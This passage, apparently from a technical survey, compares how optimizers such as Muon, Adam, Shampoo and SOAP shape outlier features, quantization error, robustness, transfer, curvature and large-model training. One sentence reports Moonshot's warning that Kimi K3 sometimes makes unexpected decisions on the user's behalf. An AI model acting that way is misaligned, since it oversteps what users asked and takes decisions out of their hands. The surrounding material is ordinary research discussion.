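Switching from Adam to the usual mixture of Muon and Adam reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using Muon for the embeddings as well reduced it by 80%, so training the embeddings with Adam caused much of what remained. Some outliers persisted, perhaps because the normalization layers still had a separate scale for each coordinate. Replacing those scales with a single one made the larger difference of the two architectural changes in this experiment, but only the full combination brought kurtosis close to its baseline.

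None of the ablations combines Adam with both architectural changes, so they don't show that Muon is necessary. Earlier experiments by Elhage and colleagues and by Kaul and colleagues suggest that a single normalization scale isn't enough with Adam, but neither group tested the extra matrices.

Park and colleagues then trained the full combination and an Adam baseline on one trillion tokens. After rounding to 4 bits, the full combination scored 35.7 and the Adam baseline 26.5. Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which the rounded Adam model did little better than guessing. The 9.2-point difference reflects the new architecture as well as Muon. Kurtosis stayed low throughout the trillion-token run, so the outliers weren't merely delayed. The often-quoted drop in excess kurtosis from 1,818.56 to 0.04 comes from the shorter runs.

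Engineers can also rotate a trained model's coordinates before rounding, which spreads out the outliers without retraining. With simple rounding to 4 bits, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14,476 for the Adam model and 45.9 for the outlier-free one. QuaRot, a method that applies such rotations, reduced these to 16.6 and 14.4. Most of the Adam model's disadvantage therefore came from how its features were oriented relative to the coordinates, as the symmetry argument would suggest.

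### Fewer outliers don't guarantee easier quantization

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) tested six optimizers without redesigning the model to prevent outliers. They trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and compared them at the same validation loss, so that differences after quantization would come from the rounding and not from better training. They measured outliers by dividing a vector's largest absolute entry by its median absolute entry. In the main comparison, they took this ratio at the input of the output layer.

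Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest. Larger learning rates increased the ratio for every optimizer, including Muon. After rounding weights and activations to 4 bits, however, the ranking was almost the reverse of what these ratios suggest:

| Optimizer | Accuracy after rounding, 760 million parameters | Accuracy after rounding, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 59.22% | 62.51% |
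| Muon | 50.00% | 47.75% |
| Shampoo | 59.26% | 63.88% |
| SOAP | 46.22% | not trained |

Accuracy before rounding was similar for all optimizers, but at 1.5 billion parameters rounding reduced it by far the most for Muon and the least for Shampoo. Neither the ratio nor kurtosis at the end of the last transformer block predicted the loss of accuracy.

To find the reason, Vlassis and colleagues split the squared relative error at each layer into the error passed on from earlier layers, the new error from rounding that layer, and an interaction between the two. The error from earlier layers dominated almost everywhere. An outlier increases the error that a single layer adds, but the total depends more on how strongly later layers amplify that error. For example, if each of 50 layers increases the squared error by 10%, the final squared error is 117 times as large as the initial one.

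The linear layers of the Muon-trained model amplified the error most relative to the signal, and those of the AdamW and Shampoo models amplified it least. Muon's even singular values might explain this. If a layer stretches the signal's direction ten times as much as the others, errors in those other directions shrink relative to the signal, but they don't if the layer stretches all directions equally. Vlassis and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their measurements show that the difference comes from how the error lines up with the weights, not from the weights' largest singular value.

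These results qualify the earlier ones but contradict only some of them. Park and colleagues found only a small advantage for plain Muon after simple rounding, and their large gain came with the changed architecture. He and colleagues rounded to 8 bits, which is much gentler, and averaged kurtosis over all layers instead of measuring it near the output. They also found that outliers near the output depend little on the architecture. But SOAP did best in their tests and worst among the 760-million-parameter models here, so a rotation-equivariant optimizer may not produce a model that is easy to quantize.

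If engineers simulate the rounding during training, the differences between optimizers mostly disappear. The largest models lost 1.20% of their accuracy when trained with Shampoo, 1.63% with AdamW and 2.11% with Muon, and the Muon model was still slightly more accurate than the AdamW model.

### Switching to Muon after Adam

Many engineers start from a finished model instead of training their own. If that model was trained with Adam, theory gives little reason to expect that further training with Muon would remove its outliers. A rotation-equivariant optimizer such as Muon treats all rotated coordinate systems alike, so it neither creates alignment with particular coordinates nor specifically undoes it.

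Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) found in *S2D* that large outliers remained when they used Muon to fine-tune SigLIP-2, an image model pretrained with AdamW. To connect the outliers to the weights, they split an activation into contributions from the singular directions of the preceding weight matrix. For the largest activation in the ninth layer, the top three directions supplied 19% of the magnitude in the older model CLIP and 99% in SigLIP-2. They therefore added a penalty that mainly shrinks the largest singular values, which reduced the outliers much more than switching to Muon did.

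The growth of outliers from CLIP to SigLIP-2 has been attributed to longer training with AdamW. Comparing these models can't isolate the optimizer's effect, because they differ in more than training length and there is no equally long run with another optimizer. A large singular value also creates a privileged basis only if the corresponding output direction lies close to one coordinate axis, because rotating a matrix can change that direction without changing the singular values.

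Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) originally reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that fine-tuning with Muon made language models easier to quantize. They later discovered that their software had replaced the chosen optimizer with AdamW in every run, so the experiment provides no evidence about Muon. They state in a correction notice that readers should not rely on the finding.

### Massive activations

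Some of the largest values in language models appear only on a few tokens, typically the first token or punctuation. Researchers call these massive activations to distinguish them from outlier features, which are large on nearly all tokens. Massive activations often occur with attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention although they carry little information. One explanation is that an attention head attends to a sink when it has no useful output to add, and that the massive activation helps create the sink.

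The outlier-free model of Park and colleagues had attention sinks but no massive activations, so sinks don't require them. In the Adam model, the scores that determine attention were strongly negative for most tokens. In the outlier-free model, they were more balanced, but the sink's score still stood out. That is enough to produce a sink because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

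*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) suggests that massive activations are harder to avoid. It studied models with 160 and 290 million parameters that have a separate, protected channel for their answer. Massive activations reappeared inside this channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made them stronger. The paper takes this as evidence that they serve a function, which is compatible with the outlier-free model if a network can perform that function another way. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that changing the training settings altered the size of massive activations largely independently of both perplexity and the strength of attention sinks. A model therefore doesn't seem to need especially large activations to perform well.

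Muon can produce larger activations than AdamW. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) compares the two in models that send each token to only some of their feed-forward networks. At learning rates up to four times the best one, the largest entries of the residual stream were two to three times as large with Muon as with AdamW. At eight times the best rate and above, they were larger with AdamW. The paper notes a similar result in the report on the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, where Muon produced larger activations at twice the best learning rate. Larger activations don't necessarily indicate a privileged basis. Kurtosis compares coordinates with one another, so if they all grow in proportion, the largest entry increases but kurtosis doesn't.

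## Measurements of trained networks: robustness, transfer and diversity

Ruan and colleagues tested whether some optimizers produce better features, meaning features that still work on damaged inputs or new tasks. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18, 11 million weights) and a small vision transformer (ViT-S, 22 million weights) on ImageNet photos, and two GPT-2 language models, with 124 million and 354 million weights, on web text.

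Each optimizer ran for the same number of passes or tokens, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each. In the image experiments, "Adam" means AdamW. In the Muon runs, Muon trained only the internal matrices, while SGD trained the remaining weights of ResNet-18 and Adam trained those of the other models. The language comparison omits SGD because it trains language models poorly. The results are averages over three runs, except those for the larger GPT-2, which was trained once with each optimizer.

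### Corrupted images and text

The networks were trained only on clean data. Ruan and colleagues tested the image classifiers on photos with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity. For the language models, they added typos to the text by inserting, dropping or swapping letters, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

| Network | Measure | Adam | SGD | Muon |
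|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Accuracy on damaged photos | 28.49% | 31.85% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S | Accuracy on damaged photos | 54.12% | 49.22% | 55.84% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Perplexity on text with typos | 39.70 | – | 37.89 |
| GPT-2, 354 million | Perplexity on text with typos | 33.64 | – | 31.92 |

Muon had the best average for all four networks, but its lead over SGD on ResNet-18 was only 0.3 points, and SGD did slightly better there on blurred photos and digital distortions. The choice between Adam and SGD mattered more. SGD beat Adam by 3.4 points on the convolutional network but trailed it by 4.9 points on the transformer.

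These scores mix robustness with general accuracy, because a network that recognizes more clean photos will usually recognize more damaged ones too. The drop in accuracy when the inputs are damaged is more informative. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) reports both numbers for Muon and Adam, using three networks trained to recognize 40 kinds of objects from points in 3D space. An equivariant network has a geometric symmetry built into its architecture, which is different from the rotation-equivariance of an optimizer. In EGNN, rotating the input rotates the network's internal vectors in the same way. PointNet and DGCNN only ensure that the order of the points doesn't matter.

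| Network | Adam, clean | Adam, corrupted | Muon, clean | Muon, corrupted | Loss of accuracy, Adam | Loss of accuracy, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.91% | 65.76% | 82.08% | 70.12% | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| PointNet | 84.53% | 72.85% | 87.21% | 75.87% | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| DGCNN | 87.10% | 75.26% | 89.06% | 77.84% | 11.8 | 11.2 |

Muon was more accurate on corrupted objects in every case, but corruption lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points with both optimizers, so most of Muon's advantage was already there on clean data. This may also be true of the language models. For the smaller GPT-2, Muon's lower perplexity on text with typos corresponds to a loss 0.047 lower than Adam's, and Muon's loss is often a few hundredths lower on ordinary text too.

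The advantage also didn't extend to all kinds of data. When Stupariu and Manolache predicted 12 properties of small molecules, Muon had a lower average error than Adam on nine, though often by less than the variation between runs. Muon did about as well as Adam on another molecular dataset and worse on a third. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) cites similarly mixed results for models of the forces between atoms, and notes that the reasons for Muon's gains on equivariant networks remain mostly unclear.

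### Margins layer by layer

To find the source of Muon's robustness, Ruan and colleagues looked inside the networks and compared the margins by which the correct answer's score exceeded the others. Only the last layer produces scores, so for each earlier layer they fitted a linear map from its activations to the network's final scores and computed the margin from the map's predictions.

Training with Muon gave the largest margins in most layers of ViT-S and the smaller GPT-2. At the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. In the larger GPT-2, the average over all layers was −3.04 with Muon and −3.07 with Adam. Margins can be negative even in a good language model, because the model chooses among 50,257 tokens, several of which may be plausible.

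A large margin should help because damage to the input must then change the scores more before the answer changes. But Ruan and colleagues didn't divide the margins by the size of the scores or weights, as the margin theorems do, so scaling up all of the Adam network's scores by 5% would close the gap. They also describe the margins as measured on corrupted inputs in the main text but on clean ones in the appendix, so it is unclear how closely the margins relate to corruption.

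### Transfer to new tasks

To test whether the features are useful for other tasks, Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained only a new linear classifier on their last hidden layer. This is a good test of features, because the new classifier can use only what the network already represents. The table shows its accuracy in percent:

| New task | ResNet-18, Adam | ResNet-18, SGD | ResNet-18, Muon | ViT-S, Adam | ViT-S, SGD | ViT-S, Muon |
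|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 94.52 | 94.73 | 94.86 | 95.58 | 95.46 | 95.80 |
| Flower species | 82.80 | 84.76 | 85.84 | 84.57 | 84.69 | 85.99 |
| Dishes | 66.72 | 68.67 | 68.93 | 71.58 | 69.22 | 71.86 |
| Car models | 49.24 | 52.48 | 52.96 | 44.75 | 40.37 | 46.43 |

Muon came first in all eight comparisons, leading the runner-up by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Several of these leads are no larger than the variation between runs, so Muon's consistent first place is more convincing than any single result. But the eight comparisons aren't independent, because the four tasks reuse the same trained networks.

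The language models were instead trained further, with all their weights updated, on three collections of instructions and answers. The Muon-trained models ended with lower perplexity on all three. For the smaller model, perplexity was 15.12 instead of 16.25 on one collection and 45.75 instead of 51.91 on another, although results on the second varied by about 6 between runs. For the larger model, it was 2% to 3% lower. These results are weaker evidence about the original features because the additional training can change them.

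Ruan and colleagues always used Adam for this additional training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that models do best when they are trained with the same optimizer in both stages, so the comparison may have slightly disadvantaged the Muon-trained models.

### How many directions the activations use

Ruan and colleagues suspected that Muon's features transfer better because they are more diverse. To measure diversity, they collected a layer's activations for many inputs in one matrix and computed its effective rank from the squared singular values. They also computed the share of the squared size that falls on the ten strongest directions. These are the averages over all layers:

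| Network | Effective rank, Adam | Effective rank, SGD | Effective rank, Muon | Top ten directions, Adam | Top ten directions, SGD | Top ten directions, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 | 96.4% | 92.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 11.12 | – | 16.00 | 86.3% | – | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, 354 million | 28.34 | – | 29.67 | 74.5% | – | 73.3% |

Muon's effective rank was 44% higher than Adam's in the smaller GPT-2 but only 5% higher in the larger one. In layers 7 to 10 of ViT-S, SGD had a higher effective rank than Muon. The ViT-S and GPT-2 values aren't comparable, because the matrix whose effective rank is measured contains one average vector per class for ViT-S and one vector per token for GPT-2.

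Stupariu and Manolache also found higher ranks with Muon, in both the weights and the activations. In the last layer of EGNN, the effective rank of the activations was roughly twice as high with Muon as with Adam. Their formula uses unsquared singular values, so these numbers can't be compared with those of Ruan and colleagues either.

### Why a high rank need not mean good features

More diverse features do not always transfer better. In ViT-S, SGD gave a higher effective rank than Adam, but its features were less accurate on damaged photos and did worse on three of the four new tasks, with clear differences for dishes and cars. In the routing task, higher rank was also associated with memorization.

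Effective rank can change without any change in what a classifier can use. ViT-S represents an image by 384 numbers per layer. If all images share one large component that accounts for 90% of the squared size of the activations, and the other 383 directions divide the rest equally, the effective rank is 2.5. If the shared component accounts for 80%, the effective rank is 5.4. But a component that is the same for every image carries no information about the image, and a linear classifier can cancel it with its constant terms. Ruan and colleagues did not subtract the average from the activations in their matrices, so differences in such a shared component may explain part of the gap between optimizers.

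In language models, massive activations could also lower the effective rank. If a few tokens have very large vectors that point in the same direction, that direction dominates the squared singular values, even when the other tokens vary widely. A low effective rank with Adam could therefore reflect a few extreme tokens rather than poor features elsewhere. Ruan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

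Stretching the activations along some directions and shrinking them along others changes their effective rank. A linear classifier can undo this by adjusting its weights, so the same classifications remain possible, although some may become harder to learn. A direction that contains only noise raises the effective rank as much as one that contains a useful feature.

The measurements show that Muon changes how activations are distributed over directions. To show that this distribution causes better transfer, researchers would have to change the rank while keeping the optimizer the same. Stupariu and Manolache state that they have not established this causal link.

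### A theorem about shared and specific features

Ruan and colleagues support their measurements with a theorem about a linear classifier. Its classes form $m$ groups of $n$ classes each, as various breeds belong to the group of dogs. The input for class $r$ in group $g$ is

$$x_{g,r}=(a\,e_g,\ b\,e_{g,r}),\qquad 0<a\le b,$$

where $e_g$ has a 1 in the position for the group and $e_{g,r}$ has a 1 in the position for the individual class. All other entries are zero. Every input thus has a feature of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and a feature of strength $b$ of its own.

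All classes are equally common, and training starts from zero with the cross-entropy loss and infinitely small steps. Because of the symmetry between classes, two numbers describe the classifier's scores at any time. One is $u$, which measures how well it separates classes within a group, and the other is $v$, which measures how well it separates the groups. Their ratio $\rho=v/u$ stays constant for two of the rules:

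$$\rho_{\text{spectral}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \rho_{\text{sign}}=1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

The ratios exceed 1 because all $n$ classes in a group contribute to the shared feature. Spectral descent changes the weights equally along both kinds of directions, but the inputs are stronger along the shared ones by a factor of $\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}/b$. Under gradient descent, the gradient is also larger along the shared directions by this factor, so the ratio starts at the factor's square, $1+a^2n/b^2$.

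For ten groups of ten classes with $a=b=1$, the ratio is 3.3 for spectral descent and 11 for sign descent. The ratio for gradient descent also starts at 11 and provably stays above that of spectral descent until the loss has fallen to about 0.0001. When the loss is 0.1, the scores have an effective rank of 54 under spectral descent and 14 under sign descent, out of a possible 99. The margins are 5.7 and 4.5, respectively.

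For each class, the highest-scoring wrong class is in the same group, so the margin equals $u$. Sign descent separates the groups much more than necessary, which lowers the loss without increasing this margin. Spectral descent has to separate the individual classes further to reach the same loss, so its margin is larger.

The theorem therefore compares the rules at equal loss and explains how Muon can have both larger margins and a higher rank. It doesn't cover corrupted inputs or new tasks, and its model has no hidden layer, so the "representation" consists of the classifier's scores. The proof for sign descent also assumes that each feature has its own coordinate. Ruan and colleagues support the group structure by showing that the input vectors of ViT-S and GPT-2 form blocks of similar classes or tokens after sorting. This supports the idea of shared features but doesn't show that the shared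 features are weaker than the specific ones, which the theorem requires.

The theorem also does not show that equal attention to both features is always better, and a preference for shared features helped in the routing task.

### Different predictions with the same error

A more direct way to compare two networks is to look at their predictions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained convolutional networks to reproduce their input, using a single image of a handwritten 7. Many functions fit this one example, including copying any image and always outputting the same 7. Networks trained with SGD, Adam and several related optimizers all reproduced the training image but behaved very differently on other images. Some optimizers needed much smaller learning rates than SGD, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule.

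The paper also proves how this freedom arises in a single linear layer trained on one image. Gradient descent corrects the layer's output only for the part of an input that is parallel to that image. The random initial weights determine the output for the rest. Muon would change the same part of the weights, since the gradient from a single example has one singular direction. Sign descent would change a different part, because it replaces the image's pixel values with their signs.

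Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured such differences on real data. Their networks predict how strongly the price of a US stock will fluctuate on the next day, based on its fluctuations over the last 100 days. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon and tested each combination on 564,795 observations. This problem is so noisy that the best method was a simple linear model, and in 59 of 66 comparisons between combinations, a statistical test found no difference in average error. (This doesn't prove that the errors are equal, because some combinations varied a lot between runs.)

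They measured the root mean square difference between two networks' predictions on the same test data. In their most careful experiment, they trained networks with the three optimizers from identical initial weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as changing the initial weights did. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on the transformer, where the predictions differed no more than those from two runs of the same optimizer.

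With the simplest architecture, the typical errors of the networks trained with SGD and Adam differed by only 0.00002, while their predictions differed by 0.059, or 9% of the typical error of about 0.63. The squared difference between their predictions was less than 1% of the squared error, so the two networks still made nearly the same mistakes on most days.

The networks also relied on different parts of the past. A recurrent network trained with Muon gave more weight to an intermediate range of days, while one trained with Adam concentrated on the most recent days. Small differences like these can matter when people act on the predictions. Two networks produced portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns, but one required trading 16.3% of the portfolio per day and the other 10.5%. No optimizer consistently led to the least trading.

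These differences come from complete training recipes, not from the update rules alone. The simplest network used a weight decay of 0.91 with Muon, 0.01 with Adam and 0.002 with SGD. In the experiment with identical initial weights, the convolutional network trained for seven passes with SGD and for 50 with the other optimizers.

### The curvature of the solutions

Researchers often describe a solution by its curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from it. Many have suspected that flat solutions generalize better because small changes to their weights do little harm. The networks of Stupariu and Manolache don't fit this pattern. The table shows the largest curvature in any direction, estimated at one trained network per combination:

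| Network | Adam | Muon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 27.1 | 128.8 | 4.8 |
| PointNet | 32.8 | 714.5 | 21.8 |
| DGCNN | 12.1 | 136.2 | 11.2 |

Muon's solutions were more accurate, though the loss curved more sharply around them. But when Stupariu and Manolache plotted the loss over a larger region around the solutions, it looked smoother with Muon for PointNet and DGCNN. Such plots cover only two of a huge number of directions, so they can look smooth even when the loss is steep in others.

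Curvature is also a poor guide to the function a network computes. For example, a model with two weights whose product should be 1 can have the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. At any solution, the largest curvature is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1), although both models compute the same function. An optimizer can therefore change the curvature by scaling the weights differently, without changing any prediction.

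The learning rate also affects the curvature of the solution. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and increases the distance, so gradient descent can't converge to such a solution. Cortesi and colleagues tested this limit by continuing to train one of their SGD networks with a tenth of the learning rate. The largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85 and the training loss kept falling, whereas the curvature stayed at its earlier level when they left the learning rate unchanged. The larger steps had thus kept SGD out of more sharply curved regions. No equivalent limit is known for Muon. A difference in curvature between two optimizers may therefore partly reflect their learning rates.

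### Equal budget or equal loss

Comparing two optimizers after the same amount of training shows which one an engineer should choose for that budget, but not whether networks trained with them learn different features. Muon often reaches a lower loss in the same time, so the features of a network trained with it may transfer better simply because training has progressed further.

In *Nexus* (2026), language models with 3 billion parameters reached a training loss of 1.577 with Muon, compared with 1.606 with AdamW, and their average accuracy on a set of tests was 39.4% rather than 37.1%. The paper attributes Muon's gain mainly to the lower loss. The paper's own method achieved similar accuracy to Muon with almost the same loss as AdamW, so a model can also improve without much change in loss. A small difference in loss may also have no visible effect. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), models trained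 with Muon and AdamW differed by 0.017 in validation loss, but neither optimizer was consistently better on seven language tasks.

Comparing networks at equal loss removes this advantage, as in the theorem of Ruan and colleagues, but in practice it means stopping one optimizer earlier or training the other for longer. Engineers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, so a network stopped halfway differs from a finished one even if both have the same loss. A better test would use complete runs of several lengths for each optimizer and plot transfer accuracy against loss. Separate curves for Muon and Adam would mean that they had learned features of different quality, while a single shared curve would mean that Muon was only faster.

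Optimizer settings can distort either kind of comparison. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), lowering SOAP's momentum coefficient from 0.95 to 0.8 while keeping the other settings at their best values raised the loss from 3.239 to 3.298. That increase is twice the gap between Muon and AdamW in *Nexus*. Most other changes mattered much less, so a search can miss an important setting while carefully tuning unimportant ones.

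Giving every optimizer the same weight decay can also bias a comparison. Ruan and colleagues set the weight decay of ResNet-18 to 0.0001 for all optimizers and tuned only the learning rate. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so an optimizer with a low learning rate gets less decay. If the best learning rates were 0.5 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam, for example, SGD's decay would be 500 times as strong. This difference may have contributed to Adam's poor results on ResNet-18. For ViT-S they tuned both settings together, which is fairer. They did not tune batch size, which can affect the rank of the weights under Muon.

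### Few measurements for Shampoo and SOAP

Few comparisons of learned features include Shampoo or SOAP. Most studies of these optimizers measure how quickly and efficiently they lower the loss. *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* compares SOAP with Adam and Shampoo on these measures. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) carefully tunes SOAP and AdamW at three model sizes and mainly reports loss, memory use and training time. SOAP had the lowest loss at every size, but loss does not measure how robust or diverse its features are.

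The few exceptions concern other properties, such as outlier features, the damage from rounding, and the vehicle features that Shampoo learned in images where a digit was the shortcut. Muon's results for margins, transfer and rank can't simply replace the missing measurements of Shampoo and SOAP, because those two optimizers also use the history of past gradients. Even two versions of SOAP can give different results. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) trained models to imitate another model's predictions and compared two implementations of SOAP, one of which splits large matrices into blocks and starts using its learned coordinates later. That version was faster, but its final error was 0.006 to 0.013 higher, which is at least as large as some reported differences between optimizers.

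## Models in use: Muon in large language models and later fine-tuning

Training a large language model is so expensive that companies usually do it only once per model. Since 2025, several have chosen Muon for that run.

### Which large models use Muon

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens (*MuonAll*, 2025). The company's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a much larger run, with 1.04 trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which uses a new version of Muon called Per-Head Muon. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), K3.1 Pro followed in November with different attention in 24 of K3's 93 layers.

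DeepSeek (2026) released the two models of its V4 series in April 2026. In the model card, DeepSeek says it used Muon for "faster convergence and greater training stability". *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* also lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 as Muon-trained.

AdamW still trains part of these models. DeepSeek-V4 uses AdamW for the embeddings, prediction heads and normalization layers, according to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026). Tucano 2, a family of Portuguese language models, also uses it for embeddings and normalization layers (*Tucano 2 Cool*, 2026). In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), AdamW worked better for the convolution weights in Mamba layers, which are an alternative to attention.

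Muon differs between models. DeepSeek-V4 applies ten polynomial rounds instead of the usual five. The first eight use the standard coefficients, and the last two use $2x-1.5x^3+0.5x^5$, which pulls singular values toward 1 (0.7 becomes 0.97, then 1.00). The extra rounds matter most for weak directions, which have small singular values. Five rounds leave a singular value of 0.0001 below 0.05, while DeepSeek-V4's ten raise it to about 1, so its updates come closer to ideal spectral descent.

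Kimi K3 uses Per-Head Muon, which orthogonalizes each attention head's block separately (arxiviq, *Kimi K3*), whereas Moonlight's version joins the weights of all heads into one matrix first. Suppose two heads respond to the same input directions, and the first head's gradient is ten times as large as the second's. Orthogonalizing the joint matrix gives the heads steps of 0.995 and 0.0995, so the first still moves ten times as far. With Per-Head Muon, both heads take steps of size 1. This is closer to the theory of linear attention, in which all heads grow together.

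### Growing attention scores

Besides speed, the developers mostly measured stability. In a pilot run on 25 billion tokens, the Tucano team tracked how much the gradient's size changed from one step to the next. The standard deviation of these changes was 0.077 with Muon and AdamW together and 0.191 with AdamW alone. Moonlight's developers examined the weights and found that their singular values were more even with Muon, as small experiments had also found.

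Moonshot found a problem in the attention scores, the numbers that softmax turns into attention weights. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest score quickly exceeded 1,000. Moonshot saw such growth more often with Muon than with AdamW. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ has an upper limit,

$$|s_{ij}|\le\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert\,\lVert W_q\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}}\,\lVert W_k\rVert_{\mathrm{sp}},$$

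where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are a head's query and key weights and $d$ is the head's width. Normalization usually keeps the inputs $x$ at a fixed length, so, as *QK-Clip* points out, exploding scores mean that the largest singular values of the weights are growing. In mild cases this wastes an attention head, and in severe ones training can collapse.

Muon limits the largest singular value of each step, but the singular values of the weights can still grow over many steps. Weight decay limits this growth only loosely. With K2's settings, the largest singular value of a matrix whose longer side is 7,168 can reach about $0.2\sqrt{7168}/0.1\approx169$, so the product of these values for two such matrices can reach about 28,700.

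Moonshot therefore added a correction called QK-Clip. If a head's largest score $S$ exceeds 100, the training program multiplies that head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{100/S}$ after the optimizer's step. For a score of 400, this halves both sets of weights and brings the score back to 100. K2's type of attention shares some key weights between heads, and QK-Clip does not change those. The scaling changes the singular values of the corrected weights but keeps their singular directions.

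In K2, the largest score stayed at the limit of 100 for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell on its own. Only 12.7% of the heads needed the correction, all within the first 70,000 steps, according to a Chinese commentary, *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek-V4 does not use QK-Clip because it normalizes queries and keys directly. The optimizer's effect depends on the architecture, as it does with outlier features.

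### Do Kimi models behave differently because of Muon?

Some users found Kimi K2's answers unlike those of other models and suggested on forums and social media that Muon was part of the reason. In the Bluesky thread *Optimizers are more important than we thought*, Kellogg conceded that K2's later training played a role but added that "it's also in the optimizer".

Kellogg's evidence was a 2025 position paper, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. In one experiment, two-layer networks learned to distinguish handwritten digits, one pair at a time. All of them became worse at the earlier pairs, but those trained with Adam declined much more sharply than those trained with Shampoo. This supports the general claim that optimizers change what a network retains, but the experiment didn't include Muon and can't explain why a language model writes the way it does.

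K2 differs from other models in many ways besides its optimizer. Its design resembles that of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained with AdamW, but K2 has 54% more parameters, 384 experts (the feed-forward networks among which it distributes tokens) instead of 256, and half as many attention heads. Moonshot also had a language model reword some of the training texts, which can by itself noticeably affect what a model knows. In a test with an early version of K2, training once on ten rewordings of each text gave 28.94% accuracy on factual questions, compared with 23.76% for ten repetitions of the originals.

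Later training is an even more obvious explanation for differences in style. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and Moonshot used the results as rewards. Moonshot also warns that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, which it attributes to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training.

Comparing many companies' models might not isolate the optimizer's effect, because the choice of optimizer can influence the architecture. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to an architecture made up mostly of small matrices, which take little compute to orthogonalize, and partly to how the company distributed the work among its processors. Developers who want to use Muon therefore have a reason to choose such an architecture.

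To isolate the optimizer's effect, researchers would need a pair of models with the same architecture, initial weights, data and later training. They would have to tune each optimizer separately. They would also have to train several pairs, because two models can differ by chance. If Muon reached a lower loss, they would also need to compare versions with similar losses. People could then judge the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

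*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports the closest large-scale comparison. It compares Muon with AdamW on each architecture, using models with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and models with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW on benchmarks, with the largest gains in coding and commonsense reasoning. However, benchmark scores are weak evidence about a model's style or the features behind its answers.

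### Switching optimizers after pretraining

After pretraining on a large body of text, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from a smaller set of example answers. Moonshot also used Muon to fine-tune K2 and recommends it to others who fine-tune the model. In Moonshot's earlier work on Moonlight, models pretrained with Muon did best when fine-tuned with Muon.

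*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* examines this more closely using two models with 561 million parameters, one pretrained with Muon and one with Adam, on about 11 billion tokens. Each model was then fine-tuned on Wikipedia text separately with each optimizer, and the learning rate was tuned for each combination. The table shows perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of its value before, so lower is better.

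| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, each model did better with the optimizer used to pretrain it. Switching optimizers also lowered the best learning rate, which suggests that large updates did more damage after a switch.

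The paper attributes the mismatch to the different implicit biases of the two optimizers. It proves that on a single regression example, sign descent finds the solution that minimizes the maximum weight, while spectral descent finds the one that minimizes the largest singular value. In the 561-million-parameter models, the singular values of the attention weights were more even after training with Muon. Fine-tuning with the other optimizer might push the weights in directions that don't fit this structure and disrupt what the model has learned.

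If so, limiting the update should help. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by freezing the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and training only a small correction,

$$W=W_0+cBA,$$

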